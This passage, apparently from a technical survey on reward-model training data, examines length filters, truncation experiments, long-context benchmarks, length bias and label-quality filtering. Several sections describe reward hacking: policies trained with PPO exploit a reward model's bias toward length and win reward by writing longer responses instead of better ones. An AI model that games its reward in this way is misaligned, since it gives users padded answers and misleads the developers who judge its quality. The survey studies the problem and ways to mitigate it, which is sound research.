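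The same study also filtered out short responses. It kept a pair only if the rejected response had a length of at least 1,878, on the grounds that unclear prompts tend to produce short, uninformative answers. The paper doesn't give the unit for this threshold, though it measures user messages in characters. If the unit is characters, and a token is about four characters, only rejected responses of about 470 to 512 tokens would pass both this filter and the one in *AutoRule*, so two reasonable filters could leave almost no data in common.

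Benchmarks have length filters too. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) took most of the prompts for RMB, the benchmark of real users' prompts described earlier, from WildChat and filtered them by length and language before 14 models wrote responses. RMB scores therefore don't measure how well a reward model handles conversations outside the accepted lengths.

### How a limit changes the match

The effect of a length limit depends on which conversations the reward model will score. In a hypothetical example with two policies, the limit removes all long conversations. One policy is a chat assistant that never has long conversations, and the other works with documents and often does.

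| Conversation length | Original data | Data after the limit | Chat policy | Document policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60% | 66.7% | 70% | 40% |
| Medium | 30% | 33.3% | 30% | 30% |
| Long | 10% | 0% | 0% | 30% |

The total variation distance between the original and the filtered data, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is 10 per cent. For any filter that only removes pairs, this distance equals the share removed, because the removed group loses that share and the remaining groups gain the same amount in total. The three rules in *AutoRule* together produced a distance of about 48 per cent from the original data.

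Filtering the original data is useful if it brings the data closer to the policy's conversations. The length limit reduces the distance from 10 per cent to 3.3 per cent for the chat policy, but increases it from 20 per cent to 30 per cent for the document policy.

There is a simple break-even point when the data and the policy's conversations differ only in the share of long ones. If that share is $s$ in the data and $q$ in the policy's conversations, then

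$$\text{distance before the limit} = |s - q|, \qquad \text{distance after the limit} = q$$

The limit therefore improves the match only if $q$ is less than half of $s$. If 10 per cent of the conversations in the data are long, the limit helps only if fewer than 5 per cent of the policy's conversations are long.

The limit's effect on the distance can change during reinforcement learning. If 4 per cent of the policy's conversations are long at the start, the limit reduces the distance from 6 per cent to 4. If the policy then learns to write more and the share reaches 12 per cent, the limit increases the distance from 2 per cent to 12. Developers who choose a limit from the SFT model's responses should therefore check the lengths again later in training.

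The distance doesn't measure how accurately the reward model will score conversations it wasn't trained on. If what the model learns from short conversations also applies to long ones, a poor match in length may do little harm.

### Filtering the validation data

A length limit can raise validation accuracy without improving the reward model. Suppose a reward model has an accuracy of 72 per cent on short conversations, 68 on medium ones and 60 on long ones. Its accuracy on the original mix is 69.6 per cent. If the developer removes the long conversations from the validation set, the same model scores 70.7. The increase is

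$$\text{share removed} \times (\text{accuracy on kept pairs} - \text{accuracy on removed pairs})$$

which is 0.1 × 10.7, or 1.07 points. The higher figure is a good estimate for the chat policy's conversations, where the accuracy would be 70.8 per cent. For the document policy's conversations it would be 67.2, so the filtered validation set makes the reward model look 3.5 points better than it is for that use.

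The risk is greater when a developer wants to know whether the length limit improved training. Suppose the developer trains a second reward model without the long pairs, and it is slightly better than the first on short conversations but much worse on long ones.

| Accuracy on | Trained on all pairs | Trained with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Short conversations | 72% | 73% |
| Medium conversations | 68% | 68% |
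| Long conversations | 60% | 52% |
| Validation data filtered like the model's own training data | 69.6% | 71.3% |
| Original validation data | 69.6% | 69.4% |
| The chat policy's mix | 70.8% | 71.5% |
| The document policy's mix | 67.2% | 65.2% |

The length limit seems to add 1.7 points when each model is evaluated on its own validation set. When both are evaluated on the same unfiltered set, the model trained with the limit is slightly worse. That model is the better choice for the chat policy but the worse one for the document policy.

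The validation data should therefore have the same mix of lengths as the policy's conversations, whatever limit the developer uses for training. The developer should test all the reward models in a comparison on the same pairs and report accuracy separately for each length group. If one data-loading program prepares both the training and validation sets, the developer can easily apply the limit to both by mistake.

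Validation sets often contain too few long pairs to estimate accuracy on them precisely. If 100 of 1,000 validation pairs are long, an accuracy of 60 per cent on them has a margin of error of 9.6 points. Reweighting the three groups to match the document policy gives an overall accuracy of 67.2 per cent with a margin of 3.6 points, compared with a margin of 2.9 points for the ordinary average. A developer can collect extra long pairs for validation even when training on them would take too much memory, because scoring them takes much less.

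Some conversations may exceed the reward model's context window, so it can't score them in full. A developer who leaves them out should report how many there were, since users will send such conversations too.

### Training on the beginnings of responses

In one experiment, reward models learned almost as much from the first half of each response as from the whole response. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut both responses in every pair to the same share of their original length and trained Bradley-Terry reward models on the shortened responses. All the models started from Gemma 2B Instruct. The table gives their total RewardBench scores, in per cent.

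| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork pairs | 75.85 | 75.88 | 76.35 | 70.00 | 69.92 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91 | 73.27 | 71.94 | 70.18 | 63.55 |
| RLHFlow pairs | 65.96 | 72.16 | 69.71 | 62.44 | 55.62 |
| SHP | 70.08 | 70.56 | 69.89 | 68.82 | 67.12 |

Qi and colleagues conclude that the signs of a better response are concentrated near its beginning. If one answer starts by saying that 9.9 is greater than 9.11 and the other starts by saying the opposite, their first sentences are enough to choose between them. The researchers included SHP because people wrote its comments, whereas language models wrote the responses in the other datasets. The pattern was similar in SHP, so it isn't only a result of how language models generate text.

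The improvement on the Skywork pairs, from 75.85 to 76.35, is too small to show that truncation helps. It is well within sampling error on about 3,000 prompts, and it combines large changes in opposite directions. With only the first 40 per cent of each response, accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4 to 81.0 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7 to 70.4 per cent. A developer building a chat assistant would care more about the drop in chat accuracy than about the overall score.

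The results are also uneven. On the Skywork pairs, keeping 33 per cent of the text instead of 40 lowered the score by more than 6 points, but cutting further to 25 per cent had almost no effect. On the RLHFlow pairs, removing half the text raised accuracy on reasoning from 59.8 to 83.7 per cent. Qi and colleagues report one score for each condition, so some of these changes may reflect differences between training runs rather than the truncation.

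A second experiment trained separate reward models on UltraFeedback for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. Their average test accuracy was 88.0 per cent with full responses, 88.3 with the first half, 79.5 with the first fifth and 70.5 with the first tenth. The first tenth therefore contained useful information, but the rest improved accuracy considerably.

These results don't show that a length limit is harmless, because each response was cut in proportion to its length. Keeping 40 per cent reduces a 300-token response to 120 tokens and a 3,000-token response to 1,200. Long responses therefore stayed longer than short ones, and every pair stayed in the dataset. A 512-token limit would have either removed the pair containing the 3,000-token response or cut that response to about a sixth of its length.

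Qi and colleagues also warn that training on truncated responses may improve benchmark scores while moving models further from what people want. A reward model that has learned mainly from the openings of responses might give a high score to one that starts well and then goes wrong, and reinforcement learning could make such responses more common. The RewardBench results can't rule this out, because many of the benchmark's pairs may also be easy to judge from their first sentences.

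### Long responses

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) later tested reward models on responses of several thousand tokens. The benchmark covers question answering, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning, and it excludes every response shorter than 200 tokens. The chosen responses average 3,208 tokens and the rejected ones 2,741, so a reward model that just scores longer responses higher has some advantage (see the next section).

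In four of the five tasks, the reward model must score the chosen response above three rejected ones, so guessing gives an accuracy of 25 per cent. The reasoning task uses ordinary pairs, so guessing gives 50 per cent. In the other four tasks, GPT-4o graded the responses and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the resulting preferences, so high accuracy means agreement with language models rather than people.

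Huang, He and colleagues' results give only weak support for their conclusion that current reward models lag significantly on long responses. The 16 scoring reward models in their main table average 70.2 per cent on the new benchmark and 71.7 per cent on RewardBench 2, which has a similar format. The models score much higher on the original RewardBench, but those scores aren't comparable because that benchmark uses pairs throughout.

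In the experiment most relevant to length limits, the researchers made 30,000 preference pairs with the same procedure, divided them into four groups by response length, trained reward models on different groups, and tested them all on the benchmark. The scoring models' accuracy hardly changed with the length of the training responses. Generative judges did better when trained on longer responses, and their accuracy also depended heavily on whether they started from a Qwen or a Llama model.

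Training only on the shortest group is similar to setting a strict length limit, and it did little harm to the scoring models. This is the best evidence here that a pairwise reward model can apply what it learns from shorter responses to longer ones. But if the researchers again dropped responses under 200 tokens, even the shortest training responses were much longer than those in Anthropic's helpfulness data, where the chosen responses average 56 tokens. The experiment can't show whether a reward model trained on responses that short would still work well.

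The same paper tested how well reward models detect a single fault in a long response. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 to answer 100 instructions at eight lengths, from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They then made two versions of each response. They inserted a false statement or a harmful phrase in the rejected version, and a correct or harmless counterpart in the same place in the chosen version. The versions were otherwise identical, so a reward model could tell them apart only by the inserted text.

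The test has 7,200 pairs, which is consistent with inserting one fault per pair and testing one position for every thousand tokens. That gives 36 positions across the eight lengths, multiplied by 100 instructions and two kinds of fault. Putting eight faults into the longest responses would have made them easier to judge.

GPT-4o, the generative judge in this test, generally became less accurate as responses got longer. It also missed more faults in the middle than at either end. The scoring reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, was less affected by length but detected faults near the end more often than earlier ones. Huang, He and colleagues suggest that this comes from its training pairs, in which the two texts begin with the same prompt and differ only later. Reading the score at the last token might also favour later text. The test included only one model of each type, so it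 can't show whether all scoring models behave this way.

The stronger reaction to late faults is consistent with the finding that the beginnings of responses are most informative, because the two experiments measured different things. In ordinary preference pairs, the better response is often better from the first sentence, so a reward model can learn a lot from openings. In the inserted-error test, the beginnings were identical unless the fault was there. A reward model can therefore do well on ordinary pairs and still miss an error in the third paragraph of a long answer.

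### Long contexts

A conversation can also be long because of what comes before the response, such as a report the user pasted in. Tang and colleagues built a benchmark for this case, Long-RewardBench, with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. It has 1,000 pairs and 900 rankings of two to four responses. The tasks include summaries, questions about documents, citations and code.

Tang and colleagues first tested four judges, all of them generative. The judges compared pairs of responses on two tasks, answering questions about one document and reasoning over synthetic text, with 150 pairs at each range of lengths. Most judges did well when the context had fewer than 1,000 tokens, and one had almost perfect accuracy on the document questions. At 4,000 tokens, all four fell below 50 per cent accuracy, which they describe as no better than random choice.

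With 150 pairs, a judge that guessed every time would usually score between 42 and 58 per cent. One judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 0 per cent on the reasoning task at 128,000 tokens, which guessing can't explain. The paper attributes scores below chance to judges failing to write their verdicts in the required format, which the test counts as wrong answers. The fall in accuracy therefore includes formatting failures as well as bad judgements.

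A second test covered all seven kinds of task and didn't show the same sharp fall at 4,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four judges on pairs.

| Judge | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.9 | 59.7 | 44.5 | 32.8 | 45.7 | 36.5 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 59.5 | 58.1 | 60.5 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 42.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 61.4 | 57.1 | 59.6 | 64.2 | 69.8 | 80.8 |
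| Gemma 2 27B | 44.0 | 13.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Llama judge did much worse as the context grew longer, while the Qwen judge did best on the longest contexts. Gemma 2 has a context window of only 8,192 tokens, so its zeros mean that it couldn't do the task, not that it preferred the wrong responses. The mix of tasks also changes with length, so differences between the columns may come from the tasks as well as the lengths. In the benchmark as a whole, summaries and safety questions make up 60 per cent of the samples at 4,000 tokens, while questions about a single document make up 45 per cent at 128,000.

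There is less evidence on scoring reward models. Tang and colleagues tested two of them, which always return a number and so can't lose points through bad formatting. GRM-Llama3-8B's accuracy ranged from 47.5 to 68.3 per cent across the seven kinds of pair, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B's from 59.3 to 83.3 per cent. The paper doesn't break these results down by length, so they don't show whether scoring models also become less accurate at 4,000 tokens or at any other length.

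Further training on data that included long contexts changed the scoring models' average accuracy on pairs very little. Over the seven tasks, it went from 58.3 to 59.3 per cent for GRM and from 72.8 to 72.4 for Skywork. Accuracy rose on some tasks and fell on others, with Skywork gaining 9.6 points on document questions and losing 7.0 on summaries. Tang and colleagues report that their method improved the scoring models on all tasks, but the overall gains of 2 to 3 points came mostly from the rankings. They note that their long-context training set was modest in size and that scoring models may need more data.

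Long contexts are hard to label correctly because even strong judges make mistakes when they have to read 128,000 tokens. *LongRM* avoids this by first selecting the passages that matter for the question. A strong model judges the responses using only those passages, and the researchers then put the irrelevant text back around them to produce the long example. A developer could use the same method to add long conversations to a dataset that has none.

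Another experiment compared a judge used on texts longer than those it was trained on with a version trained on long contexts. Llama 3.1 8B wrote two responses to each of 4,000 prompts of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, and a judge picked the better one for further fine-tuning. The model's average score on a set of long-context tasks was 35.0 before this fine-tuning, 34.6 after fine-tuning with the original Con-J judge, and 35.9 after fine-tuning with the long-context version. The differences are small, and many of the prompts exceeded the original judge's context window.

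### Do long responses and long contexts explain the difference?

The two papers seem to conflict, since length mattered little for scoring models in one but accuracy fell sharply in the other. The difference may depend on whether the response or the context is long. Many qualities of a long response, such as clear writing or a sensible structure, are visible in every part of it, so a reward model can learn them from shorter responses. With a long context, the better response may be the one that agrees with a single sentence on page 40, and training on short conversations gives a reward model little practice at finding such a sentence.

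The type of model is an equally good explanation. The sharp falls in *LongRM* all involved generative judges, and length also affected generative judges most in *Long-form RewardBench*. Separating the two explanations would require measuring scoring reward models on long contexts at each length, which neither paper does.

For now, a developer could reasonably set separate limits for the prompt and the response. The evidence better supports removing pairs with very long responses than removing pairs with very long prompts. A single limit on the whole conversation does not distinguish a 3,000-token essay in the response from a 3,000-token contract in the prompt with a one-line answer.

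None of these studies trains scoring reward models on the same conversations with and without a length limit. This experiment would be simple to run on Anthropic's data. Researchers could train one model on all the pairs, one without the longest tenth, and one without a random tenth, to separate the effect of length from the effect of having less data. They would need to train each version with several random seeds and test them all on the same unfiltered test set.

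The result would have to be broken down by conversation length. If the limit lowered accuracy on the longest tenth of conversations by 8 points and changed nothing else, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.8 points, which is easy to mistake for noise. Anthropic's test set has about 8,550 pairs, so the longest tenth contains about 855. At 60 per cent accuracy, the margin of error for that group is 3.3 points either way, so a fall of 8 points would be detectable but a fall of 2 probably would not.

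## Length as a shortcut for quality

A length limit controls the size of a whole conversation, but not the length difference between the two responses in a pair. Two invented pairs show why this matters (lengths in tokens):

| | Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response | Longest conversation | Length difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a pasted contract | 3,000 | 120 | 110 | 3,120 | 10 |
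| Question about houseplants | 20 | 400 | 100 | 420 | 300 |

A limit of 2,048 tokens removes the contract pair, even though its two responses are almost equally long. It keeps the houseplant pair, in which the chosen response is four times as long as the rejected one. If many pairs resemble the houseplant pair, a reward model can learn to score longer responses higher, and the limit does little to prevent this.

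### How a reward model learns the shortcut

Suppose people chose the longer response in 65 per cent of pairs. Always picking the longer response would then be 65 per cent accurate, regardless of content. A reward model scores each response separately, but any score that rises with length gives the same choices. If the longer response scores 0.62 higher in every pair, the predicted probability that people prefer it is 65 per cent, and the average loss falls from 0.693 (when the scores are equal) to 0.647.

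The real reasons for a preference, such as a wrong date or an ignored instruction, differ from pair to pair, so a reward model needs many examples to learn them. Length is easier to learn because it can be compared the same way in every pair. The validation pairs usually have the same skew toward longer responses, so relying on length raises validation accuracy too.

The policy can then exploit this shortcut. If the score rises by 0.5 for every 100 tokens and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the relative probability of a response that is 100 tokens longer by $e^5$, or about 150.

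In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how closely scores from reward models built on Llama 7B tracked response length. They sampled eight responses to each prompt and calculated the correlation between score and length within each set.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Accuracy of always picking the longer response | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of score with length |
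|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human annotators | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | Votes on Stack Exchange answers | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | Automatic, from prompts that asked for good or bad responses | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

The correlation was strongest on WebGPT, where the longer response won least often, so the skew in the labels can't be the whole explanation. Singhal and colleagues also tracked the score gap of every training pair over several epochs. Most gaps stayed near zero, which suggests that the reward models learned little from those pairs. Where the gap was large, the reward models had usually scored the longer response higher, whether or not that was correct. They may therefore have learned to rely on length from a few easy pairs when they could learn little else.

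### How much of the improvement was length

PPO with these reward models made responses longer on all three datasets. Average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To measure how much of the rise in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted responses into bands of 20 tokens and compared the policy with the SFT model within each band. Improvement within bands accounted for only 2 per cent of the gain on WebGPT, 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack. The rest came from writing longer responses. On Stack, the SFT model's responses were already close to the maximum length, so PPO could gain less reward by lengthening them.

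They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when the response has the target length $L$, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The table shows how often simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, preferred the resulting response to the SFT model's on 500 prompts. Average lengths in tokens are in brackets.

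| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length formula, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT responses | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length formula did as well as the reward model on every dataset, within a sampling margin of about 4 points. The simulated annotators may favour long responses, but this can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight SFT responses was longer than the length-trained policy's responses, yet it won only about half the time. Most of the gain on these two datasets also disappeared without the KL penalty. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach the target length by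 adding description. The experiment is stronger evidence against the reward models than against RLHF in general, because the reward models had learned little that improved on a rule about length.

### Balancing and filtering on the length difference

The obvious remedy is to remove the skew from the data. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by length difference in steps of 10 tokens, then dropped pairs until the longer response won half the time in each group. If the chosen response is 20 tokens longer in 500 pairs and 20 tokens shorter in 300, balancing removes 200 of the 500. In a dataset where the longer response wins 65 per cent of the time, balancing removes 30 per cent of all pairs.

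They also tried two other changes to the data. One was to train only on pairs where an earlier reward model had low confidence, roughly half of the total. The other was to add pairs in which a rejected response to the right prompt is labeled better than a chosen response to a different prompt. These pairs are unrelated to length, but they force the reward model to account for whether a response fits its prompt. Each cell gives the reward model's accuracy and the correlation of its scores with length.

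| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length difference | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Only uncertain pairs | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Mismatched responses added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing the data by length removed the correlation between length and reward on two datasets, but accuracy fell by 8 or 9 points, almost to chance on WebGPT. Some of that loss may come from having fewer pairs. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed, so a reward model can score longer responses higher even when length alone doesn't predict the labels. Adding mismatched responses was the only change that lowered the correlation on every dataset without reducing accuracy.

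Results for the policies were less consistent. On Stack, the balanced reward model led to responses of 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's, and the simulated annotators preferred them to standard PPO's 57 per cent of the time. On RLCD, the balanced version won only 44 per cent of the time. With the mismatched pairs, the win rate was 58 per cent on Stack and 44 per cent on RLCD, where responses became longer than with standard PPO. Changes to PPO itself, such as a stronger KL penalty, usually shortened responses, but the responses were still longer than the SFT model's and the reward was always lower.

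A simpler filter removes every pair in which one response is twice as long as the other. In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) used it to cut SHP from 199,000 pairs to 110,000. They then trained Mistral 7B with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses no separate reward model. The average answer shrank from 108.8 words to 56.6. Accuracy on unfiltered test pairs, measured as how often the policy gives the chosen comment a higher probability than the rejected one, fell by only 0.11 points. This measure doesn't show whether people would prefer the shorter answers.

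The small loss of accuracy is surprising because length carries much of the information in SHP. Zhang and colleagues measured how many bits a small language model could learn about the label from different parts of the input. In SHP, the full text gave 0.117 bits and the length difference alone gave 0.066, which is what a rule that is right 65 per cent of the time provides when both labels are equally likely. In Anthropic's helpfulness data, the length difference gave only 0.037 bits. When they repeated the shorter SHP response until the two lengths matched, the pair still gave 0.031 bits, so a model can learn something about the preference without length.

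This filter limits the size of the length difference but, unlike balancing, does not control its direction. Suppose the filter removes 45 per cent of pairs, and the longer response wins 65 per cent of all pairs and 75 per cent of the removed ones. The longer response then wins about 57 per cent of the remaining pairs, so the shortcut is weaker but still useful. Because the filter uses a ratio, it also treats short and long responses differently, removing a pair of 5 and 10 words but keeping one of 300 and 590.

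### Keeping the pairs and separating out length

Other methods keep all the pairs and try to stop the reward model from using length. *ODIN* (2024) puts two heads on one backbone, one for quality and one for length. Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the sum of their scores, $r_Q + r_L$, and adds a second loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{length}} = \bigl|\rho(r_Q, \text{length})\bigr| - \rho(r_L, \text{length})$$

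Here $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch. The loss is lowest when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. A third term pushes the two heads' weights to be orthogonal. After training, the developer discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality score alone.

The test used about 22,000 pairs from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written and ranked by volunteers. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.45 to −0.03, while accuracy fell from 70.1 to 69.2 per cent. The average hides two larger changes:

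| Reward model | Chosen response longer | Rejected response longer | All test pairs | Average of the first two columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.8% | 39.3% | 70.1% | 63.1% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% | 69.2% | 63.9% |

The chosen response was longer in 66 per cent of the test pairs, which favours the standard model. ODIN would be slightly ahead on a test set without that skew. It still did worse than guessing when the shorter response was chosen, so removing the overall correlation with length didn't remove the errors on those pairs. Some of the labels on those pairs may also be wrong or hard to predict.

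GPT-4 and eight college students both judged policies trained with ODIN to be better than policies trained with a standard reward model and a length penalty, when the two gave responses of about the same length. Matching the lengths makes this comparison fairer than most, because a judge who likes long responses can't simply pick the longer one.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that ODIN suppresses length too much. Their method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), also trains separate quality and length heads, but adds a third head that reads only the prompt and decides how much length should count:

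$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + g(x)\, r_L(x,y)$$

$g(x)$ can be large for a request to explain something in detail and close to zero for a simple factual question. The methods were compared on WebGPT with Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, as the backbone. The last two columns describe policies trained with each reward model, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Policy's average length | Wins and losses against the standard policy |
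|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 0.51 | 261 | – |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 125 | 25% and 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 206 | 28% and 31% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 228 | 37% and 28% |

ALBM was the only method that reduced the correlation without losing accuracy, and the only one whose policy won more often than it lost. Its responses were longer than ODIN's, which may have helped with a judge that favours length, but they were shorter than those of the standard policy it beat. Bu and colleagues report separate results for "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" pairs. They sorted these pairs by the relative lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, so the results don't directly show whether the prompt head identifies questions that need a long answer. Better evidence comes from four SHP forums, including ones on cooking and legal advice, where ALBM's reliance on length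 matched people's preferences more closely than ODIN's. Bu and colleagues also note that reward models don't exploit length with every combination of data and backbone.

A third approach, from *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026), adds counterfactual pairs, which separate length from content. Suppose a reward model scores a 300-word answer higher than a 100-word one. GPT-4o-mini rewrites the longer answer in 100 words without changing its meaning. If the reward model now scores the other answer higher, its original ranking depended on length. Kim and colleagues made several such versions of each pair and called a pair length-biased if more than half of them reversed the ranking. This happened in 47 per cent of about 50,000 pairs, but they had selected pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer, so the share in ordinary data is probably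 lower.

For each biased pair, they trained the reward model to prefer the originally shorter answer to a shortened version of the longer one. They also added pairs of equal length in which one response had lost details or gained errors. This produced 412,286 new pairs. On Chatbot Arena votes where people had preferred a much shorter response, accuracy rose from 24.9 to 49.3 per cent.

That is a large correction, but 49.3 per cent is no better than guessing. The same reward model averaged 50.6 per cent on RewardBench, compared with 48.6 before, so reducing its length bias did not make it accurate on those pairs. The reversed labels also came from a reward model's choice between responses of similar length, not from people. Even so, the trained policy's win rate against Llama 2 7B Chat, after a statistical correction for length, rose from 19.0 to 37.2 per cent, and its responses were about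 45 per cent shorter. Training with LoRA instead of updating the whole reward model left accuracy on the Arena votes at 24.8 per cent, so correcting the length bias seems to require larger changes to the backbone.

### When the longer response is better

Longer responses often contain more useful information, and all these methods have to account for that. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes an analysis of language-model judges that found longer responses win mainly because they carry more information. It also describes evidence that such judges prefer long answers even when the answers are wrong. Both can be true, since the extra words may be facts or padding.

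Filtering by word count doesn't separate pairs where the extra length helps from pairs where it doesn't. A list of all eight planets in the solar system is better than a list of three, but "Canberra" may be a better answer than a page of history when someone asks for the capital of Australia. Removing every pair with a twofold length difference discards both kinds of example. Balancing the whole dataset keeps some of each, but it removes the overall correlation between length and preference, even if people have good reasons to prefer longer answers on average.

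A developer should therefore look at the skew for each kind of request before filtering. If annotators prefer the longer response in 80 per cent of pairs for explanations and 60 per cent for factual questions, they can compare a sample of responses edited to similar lengths. If the preference remains, length was probably not the reason for it, and the pairs can stay. Otherwise, they need to check whether the edit removed useful content or only padding, and filtering makes sense if it was only padding. The developer should also measure accuracy separately on pairs where the longer response won and pairs where it lost, as in the ODIN table. Selecting pairs for label quality can change the skew again, so the developer should run these checks after the last filter.

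Filtering preference data that someone has already corrected for length bias could make matters worse. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. They compared an incorrect answer of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171, and then with a correct one expanded to about 477. An older reward model picked the correct answer more often when it was long. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to discourage verbosity, picked it less often when it was long and sometimes preferred the shorter, wrong answer.

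Fein and colleagues corrected both kinds of error without retraining. They averaged the difference between the hidden vectors of long and short correct answers, then removed that direction from each vector before passing it to the reward head. This reduced the effect of length without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. The result suggests that developers should measure whether a reward model favors long or short answers before they choose a correction.

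Even a successful reduction in length can have side effects. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with a penalty for every token. Its responses became shorter, but it expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Confidence and accuracy did not change when they trained without the penalty, so the penalty probably caused both changes. They also prove that no score on a fixed test set can distinguish a correction that works from one that moves the problem to another feature, because the difference appears only in the responses the new policy writes.

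The experiment used a penalty during reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that filtering preference pairs has the same effect. But it gives developers a reason to compare the correctness and expressed confidence of the policy's responses, as well as their length, with and without the filter.

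## Filtering and weighting pairs by label quality

Length filters ignore which response people preferred, but other filters target pairs that may be mislabeled, because a wrong label trains the reward model to favor the response people like less. The correct label can't be looked up, so these filters estimate label quality from the score gap given by an existing reward model, labels from other language models, or a second human judgment.

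### Dropping pairs with a small score gap

A developer can train a reward model on all the pairs, score them with it, and drop those whose two responses score nearly the same. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, sort the pairs by

$$\text{preference difference} = \bigl| r(x, y^{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y^{\text{rejected}}) \bigr|$$

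and train a new reward model on the share with the largest values.

The idea is that most labels come from one person. If 55 per cent of people prefer a response, a single label is close to a coin toss, yet the loss treats it as certain. If 95 per cent prefer it, a single label is a good stand-in for the whole group. Lin and colleagues measure the mean squared difference between the loss on single labels and the loss on the true preference probabilities $p$:

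$$\text{MSE} = \bigl[\mathrm{Var}(p) + (1 - \mathbb{E}[p])^2\bigr] \times \mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]$$

The experiments support the filter more than this derivation does. The first factor is small when preferences are strong and similar in strength, which seems to favour the filter, but dropping small gaps also makes the second factor larger. The formula also multiplies two averages as if $p$ and the score gap $\Delta$ were unrelated, although the method estimates $p$ from $\Delta$. For one pair, the squared difference is $(1-p)^2\Delta^2$, which is zero when the scores are equal and largest at a gap of about 1.3.

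In the first experiment, GPT-4 compared the responses in 512 of Anthropic's training pairs, 12 times each. Among the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, it gave the same verdict all 12 times for fewer than 40 per cent. Among the fifth with the largest gaps, it did so for more than half, and it agreed with the original label 83 per cent of the time. The size of the gap is therefore some indication of how clear a preference is.

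Lin and colleagues then trained reward models on 40 to 90 per cent of the pairs, chosen by the filter or at random, and used these models to train policies with PPO. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's response to the dataset's chosen response on 512 prompts. The share of pairs used is in brackets.

| Starting model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|
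| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |

Reporting the best of six subsets inflates the last two columns equally relative to the first. The filtered subsets beat the random ones by 6 to 9 points, which is more than sampling error on 512 prompts would usually produce. Results tended to get worse again when the filter kept less than about half the data. Lin and colleagues suspect that the remaining preferences were too uniform.

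A filter that drops pairs with a small gap between their reward model scores can't distinguish between two possible causes of that gap. People may disagree about which response is better, or the reward model may have missed a difference that people would find decisive. For example, suppose two programs are identical except that one deletes the user's files on exit. If a weak reward model scores them almost equally, the filter drops the pair, and the next reward model is trained without an example of the mistake the first one made.

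The filter also keeps some pairs it should drop. Because it uses the absolute gap, it keeps a pair even when the reward model scores the rejected response 4 points above the chosen one. Such pairs are often mislabeled, as GPT-4's relabelling of Anthropic's data suggested earlier, and they have the most weight in the gradient.

### How many pairs can go

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) gives some evidence on how much data a similar filter can remove, though it trains a policy with DPO rather than a reward model. A language model wrote a checklist of yes-or-no requirements for each of 130,000 user requests, then graded two responses to each request on every item. The main method kept the 40 per cent of pairs with the largest difference in grade on any single item.

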